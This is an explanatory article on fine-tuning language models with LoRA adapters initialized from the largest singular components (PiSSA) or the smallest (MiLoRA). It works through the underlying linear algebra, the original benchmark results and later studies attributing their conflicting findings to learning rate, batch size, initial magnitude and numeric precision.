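# Fine-tuning language models from the largest or the smallest singular components of their weights

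## Adapters, singular value decomposition and the starting point of training

PiSSA and MiLoRA are two methods for fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Both methods train a small set of parameters, called an adapter, and keep the rest of the model fixed. They differ in the adapter's starting values. To choose these values, each method splits the model's weight matrices into components and ranks the components by size. PiSSA (principal singular values and singular vectors adaptation) starts the adapter from the largest components, while MiLoRA (minor singular component based low-rank adaptation) starts it from the smallest.

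The inventors of each method report that theirs is the better choice. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) compared large, medium and small components as starting points on three language models and found that the large ones gave the highest accuracy in mathematics. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) made much the same comparison two months later and found that the small ones did. Both groups took training examples from the same data set, used the same two tests, and worked with LLaMA 2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

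Later re-tests attributed much of the conflict to training settings. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that PiSSA did better when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples and MiLoRA did better when the batch was small, which matches the settings each group had used. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the methods reached similar best accuracies once each had a suitable learning rate (the size of the training steps).

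### Weight matrices and low-rank adaptation

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. If the input x has n entries and the output y has m, then W has m rows and n columns, and y = Wx, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Transformer language models consist mostly of such matrices. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, count six in every block of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Four are used for attention, which carries information from one word to another, and two form a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Pretraining, the long initial training on general text, sets the entries of all these matrices.

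Full fine-tuning continues training with every weight free to change. A weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW, where the update ΔW has as many entries as W. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory for GPT-3, and that each new task requires storing another complete 350-gigabyte copy of the model.

Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, on the hypothesis that the update a task requires has low rank, so that a much smaller object can express it. They keep W fixed and write the update as a product of two thin matrices:

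y = Wx + (α/r)·BAx

Here A has r rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and r, the rank of the adapter, is far smaller than m or n. A first reduces the n inputs to r numbers, and B then maps those r numbers to the m outputs, so the outputs of BA always lie in a space of at most r dimensions. A square matrix of the width of GPT-3, 12,288 by 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. By using adapters of that rank on only the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

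The factor α/r scales the adapter's contribution. Hu and colleagues included it to reduce the need to retune settings when r changes. They also noted that with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate.

LoRA initializes B to zero and A with random numbers, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the pretrained model. If A were also zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient of A contains B as a factor and the gradient of B contains A. After training, one can add (α/r)BA to W, so that the model runs at its original speed, and subtract it again to switch to another task. Li and colleagues describe LoRA as the current standard approach to fine-tuning large models.

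However, the random numbers in A don't depend on W, so a LoRA adapter starts with no connection to what W already does. PiSSA and MiLoRA both change this.

### Components of a matrix

The singular value decomposition is a way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

The number of pieces, k, is the smaller of m and n. The vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values σᵢ are never negative and by convention are ordered from largest to smallest. One singular component, σuvᵀ, maps an input x to the vector u multiplied by σ and by how far x points along v.

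For a given rank r, the principal components are the r components with the largest singular values, and the minor components are the r with the smallest. Wang and colleagues use "principal" more broadly, since their "principal matrix" contains every component except the r minor ones.

As a small example, let W = diag(10, 3, 0.1), the 3×3 matrix with these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies the first entry of the input by 10, the second by 3 and the third by 0.1. Its singular values are 10, 3 and 0.1, and its singular directions, for both inputs and outputs, are the three coordinate axes.

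Keeping the r largest singular components of W gives the best approximation to W among all matrices of rank r or less, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. Error here is the sum of squared differences between the entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values left out. For diag(10, 3, 0.1) and r = 1, the best approximation is diag(10, 0, 0), with an error of 3² + 0.1² = 9.01. The squared entries of the original matrix sum to 109.01, so its largest component accounts for 92 percent of the total.

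The best low-rank approximation of a matrix can still miss most of it. Wang and colleagues measured a query matrix with 4,096 singular components from the middle of LLaMA 2-7B. Its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 97.36. The part along its top 64 directions, a number chosen to match the adapter's rank in that experiment, had a size of 43.64, or about a fifth of the total when both sizes are squared. The best rank-64 approximation therefore misses about four fifths of this matrix by the theorem's measure, though it captures far more than 64 random directions, which gave a size of only 1.50.

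The theorem is also only about the matrix. Summing squared differences over all entries amounts to assuming that inputs point in every direction equally often, and there is no reason to expect this of the inputs inside a trained model. Given the input (0, 0, 1), the example matrix returns (0, 0, 0.1), while its best rank-one approximation returns zero. The smallest component is indispensable if a later layer depends on that third number, but it has almost no effect if the third entry of every input is negligible. The singular values are the same in both cases, so only experiments on models can settle whether large components hold what a model knows.

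### The same model, divided two ways

PiSSA and MiLoRA both remove r components from W and use them to initialize the adapter. The rest of W, called the residual matrix, stays fixed during training. Both methods set the columns of B to √σᵢ·uᵢ and the rows of A to √σᵢ·vᵢᵀ, so that BA is exactly the sum of the chosen components. With r = 1 and the scale α/r set to one, they split the example matrix as follows, with LoRA for comparison.

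| Method | B at the start | A at the start | Product BA | Frozen matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | column (√10, 0, 0) | row (√10, 0, 0) | diag(10, 0, 0) | diag(0, 3, 0.1) |
| MiLoRA | column (0, 0, √0.1) | row (0, 0, √0.1) | diag(0, 0, 0.1) | diag(10, 3, 0) |
| LoRA | column (0, 0, 0) | random row | zero | diag(10, 3, 0.1) |

Before the first training step, all three models compute the same output. Take the input (1, 2, 5), for which W gives (10, 6, 0.5). Under PiSSA, the frozen matrix contributes (0, 6, 0.5) and the adapter (10, 0, 0). Under MiLoRA, the frozen matrix contributes (10, 6, 0) and the adapter (0, 0, 0.5). The sums agree because the residual matrix is defined as W − BA, so (W − BA)x + BAx = Wx for every input x. If the adapter's scaling factor γ differs from one, the subtraction has to include it. Meng and colleagues avoided this complication by always setting α equal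 to r, which makes the scale one. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) writes the split with the factor included, as the residual plus γBA, and counts the same number of trainable parameters for PiSSA as for LoRA.

Any two factors leave the model's output unchanged at the start of training if their product is first subtracted from W. This ensures that neither method damages the model before training begins, but it gives no reason to prefer large or small components.

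Both methods also freeze the components in the middle of the ranking. In the example, this is the component of size 3. In a matrix with 4,096 components and an adapter of rank 64, it is 3,968 components, so the methods differ only in how they treat the 64 largest and the 64 smallest.

Once training has moved the factors to new values B′ and A′, the update is the difference between the two products, ΔW = B′A′ − BA. Meng and colleagues point out that one can store this difference as an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2r and attach it to the original W, so later users don't have to repeat the decomposition. The decomposition is fast. Wang and colleagues needed less than six minutes for it, before a training run of more than three and a half hours, and Meng and colleagues used a randomised approximation to cut the time from about 435 seconds to between 4 and 23.

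The formulas above follow Hu and colleagues, who write y = Wx, with B of size m×r and A of size r×n. Meng and colleagues write inputs as rows, Y = XW, so their matrix is the transpose of the one used here and their product is AB instead of BA. A still receives the input and B still produces the output, but the u's in their equations are directions of input.

### The data behind the comparisons

Four names recur in the experiments.

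- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in arithmetic, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced; 1,319 of them form the test.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly.
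- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), consists of 164 hand-written programming tasks, and automatic tests check whether the model's program works.
- MetaMathQA is a training set of 395,000 worked mathematics problems by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, who had a language model rephrase questions from GSM8K and MATH, supplemented them with versions that ask for a missing number given the answer, and generated many solutions for each.

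Yu and colleagues built MetaMathQA using only the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, so a model trained on it does not see the test questions, though it does see hundreds of thousands of problems of the same kind. They report that full fine-tuning on this data raised LLaMA 2-7B's score from 14.6 to 66.5 percent on GSM8K and from 2.5 to 19.8 percent on MATH. Scores on these two tests are a fair measure of how well a method learns one kind of task, but they do not show what other abilities the model may have lost.

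### Three questions about the components

People arguing about starting points tend to treat three questions as one: which components the pretrained model needs for what it already does, which components should change for it to learn a new task, and which components are best to start training from, given a fixed number of steps and fixed settings.

These three questions need different experiments. Deleting components and observing which abilities suffer can show what the model needs, without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all the weights without an adapter and comparing the update with the singular directions of W can show what should change, although the changes that training happens to make may not be the only ones that would have worked. Only the question of where to start requires comparing adapters with different starting points, and the comparison is fair only if each adapter has settings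 that suit it. An adapter that starts from large components may learn quickly simply because its larger initial values make each step change BA more, whatever those components do in the model.

Meng et al. and Wang et al. both hold that the principal components carry what is most important in the matrix. Meng et al. conclude that training should work on those components directly, while Wang et al. conclude that it should leave them alone. Proving the shared premise would therefore not show which method is better.

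## The argument for starting from the principal components

Meng and colleagues present PiSSA as a change in what the adapter represents. LoRA's adapter represents the update ΔW, while PiSSA's represents part of W itself, the r principal components. In matrix form, its starting values are:

B = U√S,  A = √S·Vᵀ

Here S is the diagonal matrix of the r largest singular values, and the columns of U and V are the matching output and input directions.

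Their case for this start runs as follows:

1. LoRA's gradients are small or random at first, so its early steps achieve little.
2. The principal components are the essential part of W.
3. Training the essential part resembles full fine-tuning.
4. PiSSA should therefore learn faster than LoRA and end with better accuracy.

The claim about gradients follows from the chain rule. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, which full fine-tuning uses directly. The gradient of A is BᵀG, and the gradient of B is GAᵀ. LoRA sets B to zero, so on the first step A has no gradient, and B receives only the part of G that lies along r random directions. With PiSSA, both factors have gradients from the first step, along the directions in which W stretches its inputs most. Meng and colleagues add that a poor start may also lead to a worse final solution.

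### The original experiments

The main comparison used LLaMA 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, three open models with about seven billion parameters each. For mathematics, Meng and colleagues trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA. The batch size was 128, which gives about 780 steps, and the learning rate was 2e-5. LoRA and PiSSA had the same settings and the same number of trainable parameters, with adapters in every linear layer. For programming, the group trained on 100,000 examples from CodeFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

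| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | LoRA | 42.30 | 5.50 | 18.29 |
| | PiSSA | 53.07 | 7.44 | 21.95 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 49.05 | 7.22 | 21.34 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 67.70 | 19.68 | 43.90 |
| | PiSSA | 72.86 | 21.54 | 46.95 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 67.02 | 18.60 | 45.12 |
| Gemma-7B | LoRA | 74.90 | 31.28 | 53.66 |
| | PiSSA | 77.94 | 31.94 | 54.27 |
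| | Full fine-tuning | 71.34 | 22.74 | 46.95 |

PiSSA has the highest score in every column for every model. It leads LoRA by almost 11 points for LLaMA 2-7B on GSM8K, but some other margins are tiny. For Gemma on HumanEval, the lead is 0.61 points, which amounts to a single task. The table also doesn't show the spread across repeated runs. In the abstract of the conference version, Meng and colleagues give slightly different GSM8K scores for Gemma, 77.7 with PiSSA and 74.53 with LoRA.

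A run of 780 steps is short. Yu and colleagues reached 66.5 percent on GSM8K by fully fine-tuning LLaMA 2-7B on all of MetaMathQA, so the 49.05 in the table reflects an early stage of learning, when a fast start matters most. But PiSSA kept its lead in a longer run. Meng and colleagues trained LLaMA 2-7B on all 395,000 examples for three epochs, or roughly 9,300 steps, and tested it every 1,000 steps. PiSSA's loss fell quickly in the first 100 steps and stayed below LoRA's throughout. Its accuracy was higher than LoRA's at every test and higher than full fine-tuning's at most of them. PiSSA's gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, was far larger than LoRA's and followed a similar course to full fine-tuning's.

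PiSSA also led at every rank from 1 to 128 on LLaMA 2-7B, and on larger models, up to 70 billion parameters.

The group also compared PiSSA with LoRA on GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using two much smaller models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-base. PiSSA scored higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. LoRA scored higher only with DeBERTa on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. Its accuracy there was 90.65 against PiSSA's 90.43, even though PiSSA fitted the training data more closely, with a loss of 0.17 against 0.24.

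### Large, middle and small components compared

The experiment most relevant to the dispute with MiLoRA is in the appendix. Meng and colleagues initialized adapters for the same three models from principal, medium or minor components, trained them on MetaMathQA, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. Initializing from the principal components gave the lowest training loss and the highest accuracy on both tests for all three models.

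This is better evidence than a comparison with LoRA, because all three adapters start from real components of W and have non-zero factors. It shows that position in the ranking matters in this setup, but not why. A component of size σ gives the adapter factors of length √σ, so adapters built from lower-ranked components also start smaller. For the example matrix diag(10, 3, 0.1), the three rank-one starts have factors of length 3.16, 1.73 and 0.32. Meng and colleagues don't describe rescaling the three starts to a common size or choosing a separate learning rate for each. The principal start may have done best because of what the large components do in the model, or only because they are large.

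### Gradient size and adapter size

The same doubt applies to the gradient curves, because a large gradient norm is not evidence that the adapter has found good directions. The gradient of B is GAᵀ, so doubling A doubles it, whatever directions A contains. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compares PiSSA with an adapter that has the same principal directions but factors of length one. It proves that, ignoring terms of second order in the learning rate, PiSSA's first update is at least σᵣ times as large, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value included.

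A small gradient does not by itself mean a small step, because Meng and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Starting B at zero slows LoRA down for a different reason. Each step changes the product BA partly through A and partly through B, and the change through A is multiplied by B, which is still close to zero.

At a learning rate of 2e-5, LoRA's B stays small for the whole run. Adam changes an entry by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so an entry that starts at zero can reach only about 0.016 in 780 steps. PiSSA's B typically starts with larger entries than that. In the LLaMA 2-7B query matrix that Wang and colleagues measured, the 64 largest singular values average about 5. PiSSA scales each singular vector, which has 4,096 entries, by the square root of its singular value, so a typical entry of its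 B starts at about √5/√4,096, or 0.03. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise reports that starting B at zero slows training mainly when the learning rate is small.

If this is the problem, any non-zero start should help, even a random one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, tested this by giving A and B random starting values of equal variance. With T5-Base, a small language model from Google, accuracy on GLUE tasks rose by up to 10 percent at low learning rates, but by only about 1 percent near the best learning rate. They found the same pattern on reasoning tasks with Llama 3-8B, and offer this effect as an explanation for PiSSA's gains. Their random factors contain no information about W, so the directions of the principal components can't be the source of the improvements in their experiments.

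Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, separated the effect of size from that of direction more directly. They repeated PiSSA's recipe on LLaMA 2-7B, with the same data set, number of examples, batch size and learning rate, and then replaced the singular vectors with sine waves. These are mutually perpendicular, like singular vectors, but are the same for every model. They scaled the sine waves so that the starting product BA had the same overall size as in PiSSA or in MiLoRA. GSM8K accuracy was as follows.

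| Directions | Size of BA at the start | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components (PiSSA) | as in PiSSA | 37.6 | 51.4 |
| Sine waves | as in PiSSA | 36.7 | 49.5 |
| Minor components (MiLoRA) | as in MiLoRA | 29.7 | 39.8 |
| Sine waves | as in MiLoRA | 29.6 | 39.2 |

At rank 128, PiSSA is 11.6 points ahead of MiLoRA, and the large sine waves are 10.3 points ahead of the small ones. Size alone reproduces about nine tenths of the gap, and the proportion is similar at rank 16. The true principal directions still scored a point or two higher than sine waves of equal size. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.77 for PiSSA over three runs, so this small difference may be real.

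They also found that ordinary LoRA's score at rank 128 rose from 40.27 to 50.38 when they multiplied its output by √r and kept the zero start. That is close to PiSSA's result, without decomposing W. All of these runs used the learning rate Meng and colleagues chose, and *Learning Rate Matters* found in one sweep that the best rates for PiSSA and LoRA differ by a factor of ten.

### Whether the top components are the essential part

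The claim that the principal components are the essential part of W has some mathematical support. *CoLA* (2025) points out that it follows from the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which Meng and colleagues don't cite. But the theorem is only about the matrix and doesn't show that the model depends on these components.

The argument also assumes a sharp drop in the singular values. Meng and colleagues call r the "intrinsic rank" of W when the top r singular values are much larger than the rest, and they describe the rest as noisier and nonessential. For the LLaMA 2-7B query matrix, that would mean treating about four fifths of the sum of the squared singular values as noise.

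Even if the top components are essential for what the model already does, a new task may require changes elsewhere. Hu and colleagues examined this in the original LoRA paper. They took a rank-4 update that LoRA had learned for a query matrix of GPT-3 and measured how much of the matrix lies along the update's directions. The whole matrix had a size of 61.95. The part along its own top four directions had a size of 21.67, compared with 0.32 along the update's four directions and 0.02 along four random directions. The update itself had a size of 6.91, more than 20 times the 0.32 already present. LoRA had therefore mostly strengthened directions that were present in the matrix but weak.

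This counts against the idea that adaptation must happen in the top components. It isn't conclusive, because LoRA's matrix A starts random and the learned update may partly reflect that start. Randomness can't explain the whole update, though, since Hu and colleagues found that two runs from different random starts learned some of the same directions.

### Resemblance to full fine-tuning

Two studies of fine-tuned weights are more favourable to PiSSA. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that fine-tuning acts mainly within the space of the leading pretrained components. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares singular vectors at the same position in the ranking before and after fine-tuning. The top vectors end up nearly perpendicular to their pretrained counterparts, while the lower ones hardly change direction.

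Both studies find that fine-tuning acts mainly on the large components, which PiSSA trains. They disagree about what happens to those components, since the 2026 study finds that updates are too small to change the leading directions much. Part of the disagreement may come from matching vectors by rank. If two components swap ranks, each appears to have turned by 90 degrees even though neither has changed direction.

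The training curves offer weaker support. Gradient norm and loss each summarize the whole model in one number, so two methods can have similar curves while changing the weights in different ways. Meng and colleagues describe the similarity between PiSSA and full fine-tuning for LLaMA 2-7B. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, full fine-tuning had a much higher loss than PiSSA during the first epoch, and on Gemma-7B the gradient norm of full fine-tuning fluctuated sharply from step to step.

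Full fine-tuning also scored lower than LoRA on GSM8K with Mistral and Gemma, so imitating it can't explain why PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on the same models. Meng and colleagues suggest that PiSSA is a "denoised version of full fine-tuning", which leaves out directions that don't reduce the loss. That is possible, but a poor baseline would produce the same ordering.

The full fine-tuning baseline may be unreliable. To save resources, Meng and colleagues ran full fine-tuning in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format, but ran LoRA and PiSSA in the more precise 32-bit format. For their appendix, they fully fine-tuned four models in both formats on all of MetaMathQA for three epochs. On GSM8K, the 32-bit format raised LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy from 63.15 to 68.31 percent but lowered Mistral-7B's from 73.09 to 65.88 and LLaMA 3-8B's from 81.96 to 75.44. Gemma-7B's changed by less than a point. They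 concluded that neither format was better overall. For LLaMA 2-7B, though, the gain of 5.16 points is larger than the 4.02 points by which PiSSA beat full fine-tuning in the main table.

The likely mechanism is rounding. BFloat16 keeps only about 2.4 decimal digits (*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, 2025), so training programs commonly keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights to accumulate small changes. Without one, rounding to the nearest representable number cancels small updates, which *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified as the main obstacle to training purely in 16 bits. A typical entry of the LLaMA 2-7B query matrix is about 0.024. Neighbouring BFloat16 numbers in that range are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.00002 always rounds back to the old value. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites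 a case in which rounding kept 77 to 98 percent of the weights of small language models from ever changing during full fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues don't say whether they kept a master copy. If they didn't, the full fine-tuning in their table lost many of its updates to rounding, and 2e-5 was probably too low a learning rate for it. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the best learning rate for a small Llama model dropped to its 32-bit level when random rounding replaced rounding to the nearest value. Lost updates don't obviously explain why Mistral and LLaMA 3 did better in BFloat16, though they may have compensated for a learning rate that was too high for those models.

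The repetition by Zhang and colleagues also casts doubt on the full fine-tuning baseline. Their full fine-tuning of LLaMA 2-7B reached 60.34 percent on GSM8K, about 11 points more than in the original table. PiSSA reached 51.48 percent and LoRA 40.27 percent, both within about two points of the original figures. They therefore reproduced PiSSA's advantage over LoRA at these settings, but not its advantage over full fine-tuning.

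### Quantising the residual matrix

PiSSA has another benefit, independent of this argument, when the model is quantised. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight as one of a few permitted values (16 in a 4-bit format). QLoRA, a widely used low-memory form of LoRA, quantises all of W and adds an adapter in higher precision. Since that adapter starts at zero, it initially corrects none of the rounding error. QPiSSA keeps the principal components in the adapter at full precision and quantises only the residual matrix to 4 bits.

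Removing the largest components leaves a residual matrix whose entries lie closer together, so they can be rounded with less error. If entries are rounded to 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, the spacing is 0.133 and the largest rounding error is 0.067. If the range is −0.5 to 0.5, both halve. The 4-bit format in QPiSSA has unevenly spaced values designed for a bell-shaped distribution, and Meng and colleagues found that the residual matrix fits that shape better than W does.

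PiSSA measures quantisation error as the sum of the singular values of the difference between a weight matrix W and its stored version. At rank 128 on LLaMA 2-7B, QPiSSA reduced the average error by 10.7 percent compared with quantising W directly. The reduction grew to 19.4 percent after five rounds of decomposing the difference between W and its quantised part and putting the largest components of that difference into the adapter. On GSM8K, LLaMA 3-70B scored 86.05 percent with QPiSSA and 81.73 percent with QLoRA. This gap reflects both the smaller error and the different starting point for training.

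LoftQ, an earlier method that fills the adapter with the largest components of the quantisation error, helps to separate the effect on this error from the effect on learning speed. It also reduced the error, by 14.6 percent on LLaMA 2-7B, but when Meng and colleagues trained LLaMA 3-8B with it, the loss fell no faster than with LoRA or QLoRA, so a more accurate copy of W did not by itself speed up learning. QPiSSA's smaller error depends only on the numbers in W, and would remain even if a new task needed changes only in the minor components.

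## The argument for starting from the minor components

MiLoRA follows from the idea that the largest components are too valuable to train. Wang and colleagues divide a weight matrix into a frozen part W_p, which contains everything except the r smallest components, and a trainable part W_m made of those r:

W = W_p + W_m,  B = U_m√S_m,  A = √S_m·V_mᵀ,  BA = W_m

These are PiSSA's formulas, except that S_m holds the r smallest singular values rather than the r largest, and U_m and V_m hold the corresponding output and input directions.

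Wang and colleagues argue that W_p captures the essence of what the model learned in pretraining, while W_m contains "noisy or long-tail information", meaning random variation or rarely needed knowledge. They suspect that LoRA's random initialization lets training override important pretrained features. MiLoRA's starting directions are perpendicular to those in W_p, so training should interfere less with what W_p does. The model should then learn the new task, keep more of its earlier knowledge, and be able to use that knowledge in the task.

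Meng and colleagues start from the same first premise in PiSSA, but they infer that the small components aren't worth training, whereas Wang and colleagues infer that these components are the safest to change. According to Wang and colleagues, the methods also differ in their aims, since PiSSA is meant to approximate full fine-tuning and MiLoRA is meant to adapt the model while retaining as much of its knowledge as possible.

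### Why small components might interfere less

The argument depends on how often inputs point along the minor directions. Suppose that fine-tuning adds 5 to the third diagonal entry of the example matrix diag(10, 3, 0.1). The output for (1, 2, 0) is still (10, 6, 0), but the output for (1, 2, 5) goes from (10, 6, 0.5) to (10, 6, 25.5). A small singular value means that the matrix passes on little of what arrives along that direction, but inputs may still often point that way. If they do, pretraining may have made the value small to suppress a signal, and an adapter that amplifies it would change the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

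The phrase "noisy or long-tail" also covers two different cases. Overwriting noise does no harm, but overwriting long-tail information loses rare facts, and the loss would hardly show on a test of common knowledge. To support their description, Wang and colleagues cite LASER, which deletes small components from a trained model, and other work in which low-rank approximations did as well as the full matrices or better. These results are evidence that a model can do without its small components, but not that it learns best when fine-tuning starts from them.

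MiLoRA does not force training to stay among the minor components. Wang and colleagues considered keeping the adapter perpendicular to W_p throughout training, but chose to set only its starting values, which is simpler and leaves training more flexible. The protection therefore depends on the adapter staying close to where it began, although they found that MiLoRA's final updates lay closer to the bottom singular vectors than those of LoRA or PiSSA.

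### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA on four kinds of task. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on Commonsense170K, which combines the training sets of eight multiple-choice tests. For mathematics, they used MetaMathQA, with all 395,000 examples for LLaMA 2-7B and 100,000 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For instruction following, they used UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model responses. For vision, they used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that combines a language model with an image encoder. The table gives the average score on the tests for each kind of task.

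| Task | Model | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA 2-7B | 77.6 | 73.8 | 79.2 | – |
| Commonsense | LLaMA 3-8B | 80.8 | 75.4 | 81.9 | – |
| Mathematics | LLaMA 2-7B | 38.7 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 | 63.6 | 67.1 | – |
| Instruction following | LLaMA 2-7B | 28.1 | 28.3 | 31.0 | – |
| Vision and language | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.9 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 66.5 |

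MiLoRA has the highest average of the three adapters in every row, though not the highest score on every test. It leads in 11 of the 16 commonsense comparisons, and LoRA leads in the other five. On FollowBench, an instruction-following test with five levels of difficulty, LoRA scores higher at the two easiest levels and MiLoRA at the three hardest, leading by 6.5 points at the top level. Wang and colleagues suggest that complex instructions depend more on retained knowledge. In the vision experiments, more than half of MiLoRA's lead over LoRA comes from one of the seven tests, VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs.

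Wang and colleagues explain PiSSA's low vision score by noting that full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA on these tasks, so a method that imitates full fine-tuning may lose its advantage. This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, because full fine-tuning is only 0.4 points below LoRA, while PiSSA is 2.6 points below full fine-tuning.

Some of the baselines come from other groups. The LoRA scores for commonsense reasoning are from an earlier paper, and the full fine-tuning score for mathematics is the one Yu and colleagues reported for MetaMathQA. In the vision experiments, Wang and colleagues tested existing checkpoints for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained every PiSSA and MiLoRA model themselves, so those two methods can be compared most directly.

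Wang and colleagues did not tune the settings for any of the methods. For most of the language tasks, they used a learning rate of 3e-4, a batch size of 16 and three epochs, taken from LLM-Adapters, a framework for comparing adapters. This learning rate is 15 times the one Meng and colleagues used, and the LLaMA 2-7B mathematics run lasted about 74,000 steps instead of 780. Using the same learning rate for every method doesn't make the comparison fair, because PiSSA's factors start larger. Wang and colleagues also set α, which scales the adapter's output, to 2r for LoRA and to r for the other two methods, which doubles the contribution of LoRA's adapter. They list the lack of an exhaustive search as a limitation, and when they repeated the mathematics comparison using Meng and colleagues' settings, PiSSA performed better.

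They also compared MiLoRA with five other variants of LoRA, using rank-8 adapters on LLaMA 2-7B and 100,000 training examples for each task. MiLoRA scored 54.7 percent on GSM8K and 24.4 percent on HumanEval. The best of the others, LoRA-GA, scored 53.6 and 19.8 percent. LoRA-GA chooses its starting values from the gradient of the loss. The scores for the other variants again came from another paper. MiLoRA's lead on HumanEval is seven or eight of the 164 tasks.

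### Other runs of the same benchmarks

Other groups have since run some of the same benchmarks and got much higher baseline scores. *StelLA* (Li, Sajadmanesh and colleagues, 2025) trained LoRA and PiSSA on the commonsense data, following the paper from which Wang and colleagues took their LoRA scores, and averaged three runs. *DropLoRA* (Zhang, 2025) tested all three methods with the LLM-Adapters settings, except for a commonsense batch size of 128 instead of 16. These are the averages for LLaMA 2-7B.

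| Task | Source | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Wang and colleagues | 77.6 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Commonsense | Li and colleagues (*StelLA*) | 80.8 | 80.8 | – |
| Commonsense | Zhang (*DropLoRA*) | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics | Wang and colleagues | 38.7 | 37.0 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | Zhang (*DropLoRA*) | 40.8 | 40.2 | 39.7 |

Plain LoRA's commonsense score varies by 6.8 points between sources, more than the 5.4-point gap between the best and worst methods in the original MiLoRA comparison. PiSSA equals LoRA in one of the new runs and trails it by 2.5 points in the other, so starting from the largest singular components does not by itself explain PiSSA's score of 73.8 on these tasks.

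MiLoRA's advantage over LoRA nearly disappears in the results reported in *DropLoRA*. MiLoRA's commonsense score of 84.5 is uncertain because the paper lists the same eight MiLoRA results for LLaMA 2-7B and LLaMA 3-8B, so at least one set must be a copying error. In the mathematics results, which don't have this problem, MiLoRA scored below both LoRA and PiSSA on LLaMA 2-7B. On LLaMA 3-8B, it scored 55.7, compared with 55.5 for LoRA and 54.2 for PiSSA.

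### Principal, random and minor components compared

In the most direct test of MiLoRA's argument, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 2-7B for one epoch on all of MetaMathQA and varied only whether the adapter started from principal, randomly sampled or minor components.

| Starting components | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 60.7 | 14.6 |
| Random | 63.2 | 15.5 |
| Minor | 64.0 | 16.1 |

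Wang and colleagues conclude that adapting the minor components is important, but random components do almost as well. Switching from principal to minor components gains 3.3 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH, and switching from principal to random components gains 2.5 and 0.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not starting with the principal components.

The random sample consists mostly of components from the middle of the ranking. A random draw of 64 from 4,096 components includes, on average, only one of the top 64 and one of the bottom 64. The remaining advantage of the minor components over this sample is 0.8 points on GSM8K, or about 11 questions, and 0.6 points on MATH, or 30 questions. Differences of that size can arise by chance. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a score near 63 percent has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Scores also vary from one training run to the next, and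 Wang and colleagues report a single score for each starting point.

Even the accuracy gap between principal and random components may be due to their size. In the LLaMA 2-7B query matrix that Wang and colleagues measured, the top 64 components have a root-mean-square singular value of about 5.5, compared with about 1.4 for the other 4,032. Accuracy in their test fell as the starting components became larger, but Meng and colleagues used a much lower learning rate and found that the largest components worked best. Neither group describes rescaling the components to a common size.

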